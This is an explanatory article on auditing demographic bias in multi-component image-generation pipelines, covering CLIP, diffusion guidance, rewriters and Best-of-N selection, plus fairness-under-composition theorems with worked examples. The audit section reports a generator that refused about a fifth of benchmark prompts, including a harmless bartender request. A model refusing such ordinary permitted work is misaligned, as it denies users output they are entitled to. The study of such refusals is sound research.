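# How Bias Passes Through Pipelines of Vision-Language Models and Image Generators, and How to Audit Them

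## How an image pipeline is built and what bias in it means

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor". Most of these systems are pipelines of separately trained components, although they look like a single model from the outside. One component's output becomes the next one's input or determines which pictures the user sees. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) prefer the word "system" to "model" for this reason, and they warn that it is hard to tell which component is responsible for the final output.

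The doctor prompt specifies only a profession, but a picture of a doctor also has to give the person a face, an age, a skin colour and clothing. If 80 pictures out of 100 show a man, the imbalance may come from the component that processes the prompt, the one that generates the pictures, one that selects the best of several candidates, or more than one of these. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the components work. The two most important kinds are vision-language models, which relate images to text, and generators, which make the images.

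### How CLIP compares pictures with words

CLIP is a vision-language model that OpenAI published in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks on the pairs. The image encoder turns an image into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for text. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs. The images and texts in a batch can form about a billion pairings, only 32,768 of which are correct. Each training step adjusts both encoders to make the embeddings in correct pairings more similar and those in incorrect pairings less similar.

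Similarity here means cosine similarity. For two embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ it is

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by their lengths means that only their direction affects the value. The value is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

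CLIP learns to associate words with images from pairs found on the web. Its embedding of "a photo of a doctor" therefore ends up near images of white coats and stethoscopes and, if most of the doctors pictured were men, near images of men. The training objective does not separate what makes someone a doctor from what tends to appear alongside the word. Radford and colleagues roughly balanced the data by topic, with at most 20,000 pairs for each of 500,000 search queries, but this did not balance who appears in the images.

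### How a diffusion model draws

The generator is usually a diffusion model. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a training picture $x_0$ and bury it in random noise over 1,000 small steps. After $t$ steps the picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so that by the end practically nothing of the picture remains. A network learns to look at $x_t$ and estimate $\epsilon$. Generation runs the other way: start from pure noise, estimate the noise in it, remove a little, and repeat. Large features appear first and details last.

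So far the result could be a picture of anything. To make it a doctor, the network needs the prompt. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, whose method is the basis of Stable Diffusion, feed it in through cross-attention. At every denoising step, each region of the unfinished picture gets a weighted mix of the embeddings of the prompt's words, with the largest weights on the words that bear most on that region. (Their model also works on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end, which saves a great deal of computing.)

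Most systems then exaggerate the prompt's influence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, have the network estimate the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and push the result further in the direction of the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

A larger $w$ makes individual pictures look better but reduces the variety among them. Some of the lost variety may well be demographic. An earlier form of guidance, which Ho and Salimans set out to imitate, samples approximately from a distribution proportional to $p(x\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)^w$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to the prompt's label given picture $x$. Suppose that without guidance 60 per cent of the doctors pictured are men, and that the classifier gives "doctor" a probability of 0.9 for pictures of men and 0.6 for pictures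 of women. The men's share rises to 69 per cent with $w=1$ and to 77 per cent with $w=2$. These numbers are invented, and real samplers follow the formula only loosely, but the example gives auditors a good reason to record the guidance setting.

### Four ways of joining the two

In the first DALL-E, the generator and CLIP were separate. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, used a transformer rather than a diffusion model as the generator. They trained it to continue a caption with 1,024 image tokens, pieces from a fixed visual vocabulary, much as a language model continues a sentence with words. The generator produced 512 candidates for each prompt, and CLIP scored how well each one matched the caption. The highest-scoring image was then selected, a method called Best-of-N selection. CLIP can affect who appears in the selected image even though it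 doesn't change any of the candidates. Suppose a prompt for a doctor produces 256 images of men and 256 of women, and the men score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, a gap that would be hard to notice in a handful of pictures. If the scores are normally distributed, the selected image will show a man about 70 per cent of the time.

This kind of selection is still used. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that choosing from only three to nine candidates with a newer vision-language score, instead of CLIP's, noticeably improves how well images match their prompts. *Distribution-Calibrated Candidate Selection for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) still relies partly on CLIP features to choose among candidates.

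In DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, CLIP sits in front of the generator. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built DALL-E 2 around a CLIP whose weights they left untouched. A first model, the prior, takes the caption $y$ and produces a CLIP image embedding $z_i$, roughly a summary of a picture that does not exist yet. A diffusion model, the decoder, then draws a picture $x$ to match:

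$$P(x\mid y) = P(x\mid z_i,y)\,P(z_i\mid y)$$

This split is informative for an audit because the decoder mostly varies what the embedding leaves out. If the embedding encodes the doctor's perceived gender, the prior has determined it before the decoder starts drawing. The system also includes a small Best-of-N step, in which it samples two image embeddings and keeps the one closer to the caption's text embedding.

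Stable Diffusion has no such prior and passes the text embedding straight to the generator. Rombach and colleagues had trained their text encoder jointly with the generator, but *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion typically uses a ready-made CLIP text encoder. It therefore inherits whatever CLIP learned about doctors.

Newer systems use a much larger model to encode the prompt. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey, traces the move from CLIP to T5, a large text-only encoder, and then to vision-language models, which process text and images together. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen-Image sends the prompt to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, preceded by a fixed instruction to describe the image's colours, shapes, textures and so on. Such an instruction is called a system prompt, and it can itself shift the demographics of the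 people in the generated images. The generator receives the vision-language model's internal numerical representations rather than any text it writes.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with an added prompt rewriter, a language model that expands a short prompt into a detailed one before it reaches the encoder. The developers trained the rewriter by removing details from detailed image descriptions and having it put them back. If a description of a male doctor in his fifties was cut to mention only a doctor, the rewriter learned to make the doctor a man. The system also uses CLIP to filter the training data and tunes the generator against several reward models, which score qualities such as aesthetics, fit to the prompt and the look of portraits. The product therefore has at least five places where a separately trained model can affect how the doctor is depicted.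 Some of these may become harder to inspect. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) proposes distilling the rewriting into the text encoder, which would leave auditors no rewritten prompt to read.

The fourth design is a loop. A describer, meaning a vision-language model such as LLaVA that puts images into words, describes the finished picture, and the description becomes the prompt for the next one. Luccioni and colleagues did not build a loop, but they ran a captioning model over pictures that three systems had made from prompts naming only a profession, and 97.66 per cent of the captions contained a gendered word such as "man" or "woman". In a loop with that captioner, "a photo of a doctor" would nearly always come back as a caption mentioning a man or a woman, which would largely fix the person's gender in the next picture. The wording of the request matters, though, since only 45.56 per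 cent of the answers were gendered when they asked a question-answering model for the word that best described the person's appearance.

A slower loop runs through training data. Qwen-Image learned partly from captions that another Qwen vision-language model had written.

### Four things that "bias" can mean

Bias in an image pipeline most often means a skewed demographic share, where the share is the fraction of pictures for a prompt in which viewers perceive the person as belonging to some group. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) count a skew as bias only when the prompt leaves the attribute open. They therefore can't use "a photo of a female doctor" to measure gender bias, but they can use it to measure bias in age or ethnicity.

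Whether a share counts as skewed can depend on the reference distribution. Park and colleagues compare against equal shares. Luccioni and colleagues compare against US labour statistics, in which women make up 47.03 per cent of workers on average across the 146 professions they tested. Among the captions that mentioned gender, women accounted for 38.04 per cent with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.45 per cent with Stable Diffusion 2 and 19.96 per cent with DALL-E 2. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that the captioner has biases of its own. The two references give much the same result for these averages, but they can give different results for single professions. If nine in ten workers in a trade are men, and so are nine in ten of the people pictured, the pipeline is accurate compared with labour statistics but badly skewed compared with equal shares. The right reference depends on whether the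 pictures are meant to mirror the workforce or to avoid reinforcing its imbalances, and auditors have to state which aim they are using.

Stereotyped association is a matter of what goes with what. Half the doctors might be women while every woman is comforting a child and every man is operating. Park and colleagues give a real case: the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, although it mentioned neither race nor hair. Association can also be measured inside the model. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, take the embedding $w$ of a concept such as "doctor", a set $A$ of male words or images and a set $B$ of female ones, and compute

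$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means that the concept lies closer to the male set.

A pipeline can show groups in balanced proportions and still produce worse images of some of them. For example, doctors with dark skin may more often come out with distorted faces, or without the stethoscope that the prompt asked for. A count of who appears would not detect this. Describers can also work less well for some groups. Luccioni and colleagues cite earlier work in which captioning models wrote poorer captions for images of people with darker skin.

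Sexualised depiction means revealing clothes, suggestive poses or framing that the prompt did not ask for. It becomes a group bias when it happens more to one group, for instance to women doctors and not to men. It needs to be measured separately, partly because the obvious remedy, filtering explicit material out of the training data, can make other biases worse. Luccioni and colleagues recount that when DALL-E 2's developers tried this, the filtering contributed to bias amplification, and the developers had to add further corrections.

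### Inherited, amplified, compounded and cancelled bias

Any of these biases can change as it passes through a pipeline. Inherited bias is already present in a component and carries through to the output. For example, the text encoder may place "doctor" slightly closer to men than to women, and the images of doctors then also skew towards men. Amplified bias grows along the way, as when a slight skew in the embedding becomes a strong one in the images.

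Mandal and colleagues tried to measure the difference with two metrics. "Diffusion Bias" is the gap between the size of the association score in the generated images and its size in CLIP's text embeddings. "Bias Amplification" divides scores that compare images and text by CLIP's text score. For "doctor", DALL-E 2 has a gap of 0.00 and a ratio of 1.3, and Stable Diffusion 2 has 0.01 and 1.77. DALL-E 2 probably shows no gap despite a 30 per cent increase in bias because the scores are tiny. Four of them add up to 0.07, so they average under 0.02, and a 30 per cent increase almost disappears when rounded to two decimal places.

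The ratio also becomes very large when CLIP's text score is close to zero, which is probably why gymnastics gets 26.06. The gap compares only sizes, so a generator that turned a lean towards men into an equally strong lean towards women would score zero. The measures are a reasonable first attempt at looking inside the pipeline, but the doctor figures are too small to support strong conclusions.

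Bias can compound only when at least two components are biased. Suppose that a rewriter turns "a photo of a doctor" into "a photo of a male doctor" one time in five and otherwise leaves the prompt alone. With a balanced generator, 60 per cent of the doctors in the output would be men. With a generator that draws men 60 per cent of the time when given the plain prompt, the share would rise to 68 per cent, because the generator's bias applies to the four prompts in five that the rewriter left alone. Luccioni and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet established whether biases in text and in images compound this way in real systems.

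Cancellation is the opposite case, and Mandal and colleagues suggest using it deliberately, by pairing a text encoder that leans towards men with a generator that leans towards women. If the rewriter asks for a woman in one prompt out of six, the output of the generator that draws 60 per cent men becomes exactly half men. But both components are still biased, and the output is balanced only for prompts where the generator would otherwise draw 60 per cent men. If the generator draws men for only 20 per cent of its nurses, the same rewriter lowers that to about 17 per cent.

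## Why a pipeline can be biased when each part passes its test

Unbiased components can form a biased pipeline, so the simplest audit, which tests each component on its own and approves the pipeline if they all pass, can miss bias. Researchers who study hiring, advertising and recommender systems have been proving this since about 2017 under the name "fairness under composition", where composition means joining several decisions into one system. Most of their examples need only a little arithmetic, and much of that arithmetic applies to images.

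### Two-stage hiring

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) describes a company that receives 100 applications, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority group. The company interviews 20 applicants and hires 2. Both groups have the same proportion of qualified people, and the company picks only qualified ones. If it treats the groups alike at both stages, on average it interviews 18 people from the majority and 2 from the minority, and hires 1.8 and 0.2.

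If the company gives minority applicants three times the majority's chance of an interview and then hires even-handedly, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires an average of 1.5 and 0.5. It hires the same numbers if it interviews even-handedly and applies the threefold preference when hiring. If the interviewers triple the minority's chances and the hiring managers cut them to a third, the company hires 1.8 and 0.2, the same as if both stages were even-handed. An outsider therefore can't tell from the final numbers which stage favoured whom, or whether any did.

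In each case the ratios multiply. If a minority applicant has $r_1$ times the majority's chance of passing the first stage and $r_2$ times the majority's chance of passing the second, the overall ratio is $r_1 r_2$. Bower and colleagues prove this for a standard called equal opportunity, which compares only the qualified members of each group. They assume that the company hires nobody without an interview, that the first ratio compares people who are qualified for the job and not merely for an interview, and that the second compares qualified people who got an interview.

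That last assumption is the most likely to fail, because recruiters see only a CV. Suppose each group contains 100 people who could do the job, but 80 in one group and 40 in the other have had enough help to write a good CV. (The numbers are invented, but Bower and colleagues describe the same situation.) Recruiters who interview everyone with a good CV treat equally good CVs the same, and managers who then hire every capable interviewee are also fair. The company still hires 80 people from one group and 40 from the other.

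### How biases multiply and cancel

The same arithmetic works for images. Say that $m_0$ images of men and $w_0$ images of women enter a series of $n$ filters, and that filter $k$ lets through a fraction $a_k$ of the men's images that reach it and $b_k$ of the women's. The odds of men to women at the end are

$$\frac{m_n}{w_n} = \frac{m_0}{w_0}\times\frac{a_1}{b_1}\times\cdots\times\frac{a_n}{b_n}$$

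Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of male and female doctors, and its images then pass through three filters, for safety, image quality and fit to the prompt. Each filter on its own would turn an even split into 60 men and 40 women, multiplying the odds that a doctor is male by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by $1.5^3 = 3.375$, which gives about 77 men to 23 women. An auditor who tested each filter on 50 images could easily miss the individual shifts, because a fair coin gives at least 30 heads (60%) in 50 tosses about one time in ten.

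Opposite biases cancel by the same rule. If one filter multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the next multiplies them by two thirds, a 50/50 split stays 50/50. The pipeline passes its test even though both filters fail theirs. If the developers then repair only the second filter, the output moves to 60/40, which is a further risk of cancelling biases on purpose. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021) give the same warning about recommender systems in *Practical Compositional Fairness*: when two components have equal and opposite biases, improving one makes the whole system worse.

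The formula is true for filters as long as each fraction describes the images that actually reach the filter. If an auditor instead tests each filter separately on the same set of images and multiplies the results, the product is a prediction and can be wrong. The prediction holds if each filter's factor depends only on the group, and not on anything else in the image that an earlier filter may have acted on. Suppose 60 per cent of the men's images and 40 per cent of the women's include a stethoscope, and two filters both reject any image without one. Each filter alone turns an even split into 60/40. Multiplying predicts 69/31 after both, but the second filter has nothing left to remove, so the split stays at 60/40.

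Components that change the prompt don't follow the odds rule either, because they don't remove images. The earlier rewriter, which adds "male" one time in five, moves a balanced generator to 60 per cent men, just as each filter does. If the generator drew men for only 20 per cent of its nurses, the rewriter would raise that share to 36 per cent, while the odds rule predicts 27 per cent.

Small batches also limit what later stages can correct. Bower and colleagues point out that if a company interviews only one or two people from a minority, fair hiring afterwards can't make up for it. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers language models that look up documents before answering, similarly notes that no later stage can recover a document that the initial search left out. Best-of-N selection has the same problem. If a generator draws men 95 per cent of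 the time and makes four candidates, 81 per cent of the batches contain no women. Even a scorer that chose a woman whenever possible could show one only 19 per cent of the time.

### Fair parts that make an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, start from a demanding standard called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar in the ways that matter for a task have similar chances of a good outcome. If $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the chances for two people $u$ and $v$, and $D(u,v)$ measures how much they differ in those ways, then $|p_u - p_v|$ must not exceed $D(u,v)$.

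Dwork and Ilvento's main example has two advertisers competing for one space on a web page. One advertises jobs and the other household goods, and the household advertiser wins whenever both bid. Two people are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser treats them identically and bids for each half of the time. The household advertiser bids for the first person 80 per cent of the time and for the second 20 per cent, which is fair by its own standard because the first person is much more interested in household goods. The first person therefore sees the job advertisement with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ and the second with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. (The probabilities are invented to fit the proof.) Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, and any rule for settling ties, some pair of fair advertisers produces an unfair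 result.

Repeating a fair decision can also produce an unfair result. Suppose a college admits one student with probability 0.5 and a much weaker one with probability 0.01, and the gap of 0.49 is the largest their qualifications justify. If both apply to two such colleges that decide independently, their chances of getting into at least one are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the gap grows to 0.73.

Something similar can happen with pictures of doctors. Suppose that one filter keeps only images with a white coat, that another keeps only images with a stethoscope, and that a generator draws 100 men and 100 women as follows:

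| | Coat and stethoscope | Coat only | Stethoscope only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Women | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The coat filter and the stethoscope filter each keep 50 men and 50 women when used alone. Together they keep 40 men and 10 women, so 80 per cent of the remaining doctors are men. Testing each filter separately would find no bias. The bias arises because the generator shows a coat and a stethoscope together more often in images of men than of women, even though each feature is equally common in both.

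Parity between two large groups can also hide disparities within them. In the advertising example, the job advertiser may notice that it is reaching too few women and raise its bids for all women. Dwork and Ilvento show how this can restore the balance between men and women while still leaving out mothers, because the household advertiser keeps outbidding the job advertiser for them. Likewise, if a later scorer rejects older women, a pipeline could reach equal numbers of male and female doctors by adding only young women.

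Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system can't safely establish whether the system is fair or unfair. Their paper also shows that seemingly unfair components can form a fair system. Later writers have mostly agreed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls for analysing a system's bias as a whole for this reason. In *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), an account of fairness work at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues suggest that a single model may be the wrong level at which to impose fairness requirements.

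### When the rest of the batch matters

So far, each item has passed or failed independently of the others. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies systems in which the outcome also depends on which other candidates remain. In its main example, a company hires a team and later promotes the team's best performer. Each step is fair by its own standard, because similar applicants have similar chances of joining the team, and similar members of the same team have similar chances of promotion.

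Equally qualified people can have different chances of promotion because their teams differ. In one of the paper's examples, Alice, Eve and Frank all have a qualification of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice and Eve are on the same team and each have a 35 per cent chance of promotion. Frank has a 57 per cent chance because his colleagues are weaker. George, who is on Frank's team, has a qualification of 0.6 and a 36 per cent chance. Bob is more qualified than George, at 0.7, but has only a 25 per cent chance because he is on Alice and Eve's team.

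A company can produce such differences by accident, for example by putting talented minority recruits on the same team so that they can support each other, which makes them compete for one promotion. It can also produce them deliberately, by pairing almost every minority recruit with a slightly better majority colleague. Dwork and colleagues show that the unfairness has no upper limit, even with only two stages, and that audits of average team quality or average scores can miss it.

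Best-of-N selection can favor one group even when both groups receive the same scores overall, because it compares each candidate only with the others in its batch. Suppose a prompt rewriter places a doctor in ten different scenes, and the generator draws one man and one woman for each. In nine scenes the scorer puts the man one point ahead, by 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and so on up to 10 to 9. In the tenth scene the woman gets 10 points and the man gets 1. Men and women have each received every score from 1 to 10 exactly once, so the two sets of scores are identical, and the generator has drawn equal numbers of each. Yet the pipeline shows a man in nine scenes out of ten. To find this bias, an auditor has to record which candidates competed with each other.

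Dwork and colleagues also prove that a scorer can be safely combined with a fair first stage if its scores don't depend on the rest of the team. CLIPScore compares one image with one prompt, so its scores don't depend on other candidates, but choosing the highest score in a batch makes each image's selection depend on them. A filter that kept every image above a fixed score would avoid this particular problem. With a threshold of 5.5, it would keep five men and five women from the ten scenes.

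### When fair parts are enough

Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* that if every stage is fair to the candidates who actually reach it, the final selection is fair. This holds for both equal selection rates and equal opportunity. By the multiplication rule, the ratio between two groups' final rates is the product of the ratios at each stage, so if every stage's ratio is 1, the final ratio is also 1.

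Whether a filter introduces bias depends mostly on which images reach it. Suppose 50 male and 50 female doctors pass the coat filter, but 40 of the men and only 10 of the women have a stethoscope. Testing the stethoscope filter on those 100 images would reveal the bias, even though a test on the generator's full output did not. Auditors can therefore learn much more about a component by testing it on the images that earlier stages pass to it.

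Fairness at every stage is enough to make the final selection fair, but it isn't necessary, and it can lower precision, the fraction of selected people who are suitable. In experiments on three standard datasets, Emelianov and colleagues found that the best selection that was fair only at the end was up to 1.6 times as precise as the best that was fair at every stage.

Wang and colleagues ask when separate tests of scorers are enough. They study recommender systems that multiply several scores, and they begin with a counterexample about four books. The system ranks each book by the chance that a reader clicks on it times the rating the reader would then give:

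| | Non-white author, book 1 | Non-white author, book 2 | White author, book 1 | White author, book 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating after a click | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either score alone puts the books by non-white authors first and last and the books by white authors in between, which Wang and colleagues count as equal exposure. Multiplying the two scores puts both books by white authors at the top. An image pipeline that multiplied a score for fit by a score for beauty could become biased in the same way.

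Their theorem gives conditions under which this can't happen. It uses the logarithms of the scores, because multiplying scores adds their logarithms. Each component must give the two groups the same median log score. Within each group, the log scores from each component must be distributed symmetrically around their median, and so must their sums. The two groups' combined scores then have equal medians too. Medians generally don't add up the way means do, but in a symmetric distribution the median equals the mean, so here they do.

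The books narrowly fail the first condition. Both groups have a median of 0.25 on each raw score, but on the log scale the medians correspond to 0.20 for the non-white authors and about 0.24 for the white authors. An auditor who checks the raw scores instead of their logarithms could therefore conclude that the theorem applies when it doesn't.

Wang and colleagues also tested their idea on simulated scores, measuring the gap in exposure between groups, where 0 means equal exposure. With two independent scores that both favoured one group, the gap was 0.53. Correcting only one score reduced it to 0.49 or 0.37, depending on which score they corrected, while correcting both nearly eliminated it. They then changed the data so that, in the disadvantaged group, items with a high first score had a low second score. After this change, correcting both scores still left a gap of 0.25.

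Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of symmetry, but differences in spread probably account for much of it. When high scores on one component go with low scores on the other, the products of the two scores cluster near the middle. By a rough calculation from their settings, the disadvantaged group's products varied less than half as much as the other group's after the correction, so few of them could reach the top of the list.

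The results on real data were better. On a German dataset of credit applicants, correcting all four components reduced the gap between men and women from 0.22 to 0.07. On a large production recommender, no single correction was enough to make the system fair, but correcting all the components separately was very effective. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that correcting only the component that reorders the search results can be enough. The two findings are compatible because the number of components that need correcting depends on the system. In both cases, the evidence that a correction has worked comes from the final output.

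### Equal averages, unequal spread

The theorem about scorers assumes that all that matters is whether an item ranks in the top or bottom half. This restriction is important for images because best-of-N selection shows only the top-ranked item, and equal medians don't guarantee that this choice is unbiased.

Suppose that a scorer gives images of male and female doctors the same average score, and that the scores in both groups are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for one group and 1.2 for the other. If the groups are equally common among 16 candidates, the more variable group has the highest score about 61 per cent of the time, yet a comparison of average scores would find no difference. The effect grows with the number of candidates. With two candidates, each group has the highest score half the time. With 512, the number that the first DALL-E used, the more variable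 group has it about 83 per cent of the time.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves the general rule for large pools. When two groups have the same mean, selecting fewer than half of the candidates favours the more variable group, and selecting more than half favours the less variable one. At exactly half, the selection rates are equal, which fits the condition in the theorem about recommenders. The same scorer can therefore favour a group in one role and disadvantage it in another. If a pipeline used the scorer above to discard the worst tenth of its images, it would discard about 12 per cent of the more variable group's images and 8 per cent of the other group's.

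One group's scores can be more spread out because the scorer is less reliable for people it saw less often in training. Emelianov and colleagues model this case with two groups of equally good candidates, where only the noise in the estimates differs. The top scores in the noisier group then depend more on luck. The researchers prove that selecting from both groups at equal rates removes the imbalance and raises the average quality of those selected. In a pipeline, balancing the groups among the doctors shown could therefore improve the pictures. The result doesn't apply if one group's images really do vary more in quality, so an auditor who finds unequal spread would need human ratings to tell which case it is.

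Averages can also hide spread in yes-or-no decisions. Dwork and Ilvento describe two groups that both have an average success rate of 75 per cent. Everyone in the first group has a 75 per cent chance. In the second group, half the people have a 50 per cent chance and the rest are certain to succeed. After two attempts, 93.75 per cent of the first group have succeeded at least once, but only 87.5 per cent of the second.

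### Which results apply to people who do not exist

Only some of the theorems apply when a pipeline generates a picture of a doctor, because there are no applicants who could lose a job when a scorer rejects the picture.

The results about group shares carry over unchanged, because their proofs apply to any items that have a group and a score, whether those are people, books or pictures. These results include the multiplication rule, the guarantee for stages that are fair to whatever reaches them, the conditions for combining scores and the effect of unequal spread. Applying them to pictures requires someone to decide which group each pictured person appears to belong to, whereas a job applicant can be asked.

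Equal opportunity can be applied to images only if an auditor can say what makes an image "qualified". Fit to the prompt is a natural choice. A filter that selects for beauty would then raise the same problem as the recruiters who see only CVs, because it might treat equally beautiful images equally and still reject a larger share of the accurate pictures of older doctors than of younger ones.

Individual fairness is harder to transfer because it is meant to protect the individual who gets the worse outcome, and a rejected image has no interests to protect. An auditor could still call two images similar if they differ only in the apparent gender of the doctor, and require that they have similar chances of selection. The counterexamples would remain mathematically valid, and the one about batches shows where to look for a hidden skew. A skewed set of pictures can harm the people who see it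 and members of the groups it depicts, but the harm comes from the pattern across many pictures. Unequal treatment of two similar images is therefore more a clue to possible bias than a wrong in itself. Individual fairness does apply in its original sense if the pipeline accepts photographs of real people, for example to describe or edit them, because the person in a photograph can then get a worse result than someone similar.

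None of the theorems covers the step from text to image. They apply to systems that select from existing candidates, such as filters, scorers and Best-of-N selection, but an embedding contains no men or women to count. If the embedding for "doctor" leans slightly towards men, no rule of composition determines whether 55 or 95 per cent of the doctors the generator draws will be men, so the auditor has to generate the pictures and count the men and women in them.

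## Mapping the pipeline and designing the test

Before anyone generates a picture, the auditor maps the pipeline's components, decides what to save from each one, and writes down what result would count as biased. This work comes first because some evidence, such as the pictures that a scorer rejected, disappears when the run ends, and because an auditor who picks a standard after seeing the results can usually find one that the pipeline passes.

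### What to record at each component

Seven kinds of component can affect a picture of a doctor, though few pipelines have them all:

| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Version, rules and thresholds; group shares before and after filtering; a sample of the rejected items |
| Prompt rewriter | Version, system prompt, randomness setting and seed; the original prompt and every rewritten one |
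| Text encoder | Version; any fixed instruction added to the prompt; the length at which it cuts prompts off; the embedding |
| Generator | Version, guidance setting, number of steps, resolution and seed; every picture, before any selection |
| Scorer | Version; the text it compared the pictures with; every candidate's score and batch; the rejected candidates |
| Safety filter | Version and threshold; whether it acted on the prompt or the picture; every refusal and blocked picture |
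| Describer | Version, the question put to it, settings and seed; the full description |

An auditor needs the rejected candidates to tell whether a scorer picked men from balanced batches or had only men to pick from. The auditor needs the rewritten prompts just as much. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a rewriter that turns "a doctor" into a set of prompts for different groups, in proportions the user chooses. It saves the original prompt, the rewritten ones, the intended percentages, a confidence score and the sources of the statistics, so an outsider can check each step.

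In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) identify another possible source of bias inside the generator. They argue that working on compressed images, as Stable Diffusion does, may discard details of darker skin or non-Western faces. They do not measure this effect, but an auditor can easily test for it by compressing and expanding photographs of real people, without generating anything, and comparing the results with the originals.

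The seed determines the random noise the generator starts from. The auditor needs many different seeds to measure a demographic share. Reusing the same seeds helps when comparing two versions of a pipeline, because each pair of pictures then starts from the same noise. Experiments that swap one component at a time depend on this pairing.

Commercial products often hide the seed and most of the intermediate output. The auditor can still record the date, the exact model name, the access route and the request settings. Default settings are a sensible choice because most users never change them.

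The log should also record refusals. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 1,831 prompts to Google's Nano Banana 2, three times each, and got no picture for 21.2 per cent of the requests. The rate was 44.0 per cent for prompts about race and 19.0 per cent for prompts about professions. One refused prompt was a harmless one about a bartender taking an order. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused only 0.3 per cent of requests. Dai and colleagues advise reporting the refusal rate for each type of prompt and not guessing what the missing pictures would have shown.

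Suppose a filter blocks 44 of 100 finished pictures, and 30 of the remaining 56 show men. Men appear in 54 per cent of the visible pictures, but their share of all 100 could have been anywhere from 30 to 74 per cent, depending on whom the blocked pictures showed.

### Choosing the harm and the groups

The auditor next decides what kind of harm to look for, because a test for one kind can miss another. Counting the people in each group wouldn't show whether the generator makes some groups more attractive than others. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators with prompts that named a group, a sex and an occupation but never mentioned looks. Faces from prompts for Nigerian people scored lowest on all three automated measures of attractiveness. On the main measure, white faces outscored Black ones by 0.61 standard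 deviations, compared with 0.23 in photographs of real people, so bias toward white faces in the measure is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether such pictures affect real people. They asked 570 US adults to assess job applicants. Some participants saw a mix of attractive AI-generated faces and real photographs, and they selected 72.5 per cent of the applicants with real photographs for an interview. Participants who saw only real photographs selected 77.4 per cent of the same applicants. The researchers had chosen the AI faces for their looks, so ordinary AI-generated faces may have a weaker effect.

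Smith and colleagues list further harms that a simple count would miss. One is role reversal in scenes with two people, where a prompt for a boy feeding a woman produces a woman feeding a boy.

The choice of groups also affects the result. Alvero and colleagues found that prompts for "Nigerian" and "Black" people gave different scores, so one label can't stand in for the other. Nizam and Davis put racial categories in their prompts, because official statistics use them, but measure skin tone in the pictures, because nobody can reliably read race from a face. Matching a racial target therefore doesn't guarantee any particular mix of skin tones. (Whoever assigns the labels will also make errors.)

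### Equal shares, labour statistics or population shares

Smith and colleagues found that papers on image generators rarely defend the distribution they compare against. There are three main candidates.

The argument for equal shares is that the prompt "a doctor" requires only one plausible doctor, and a woman is as plausible as a man. A generator that repeats today's imbalances in millions of pictures may also lead people to believe that some groups don't belong in a profession. But the target share depends on how the auditor divides people up. It is 25 per cent for each group with four racial categories, and about 17 per cent with the six skin types that Nizam and Davis use.

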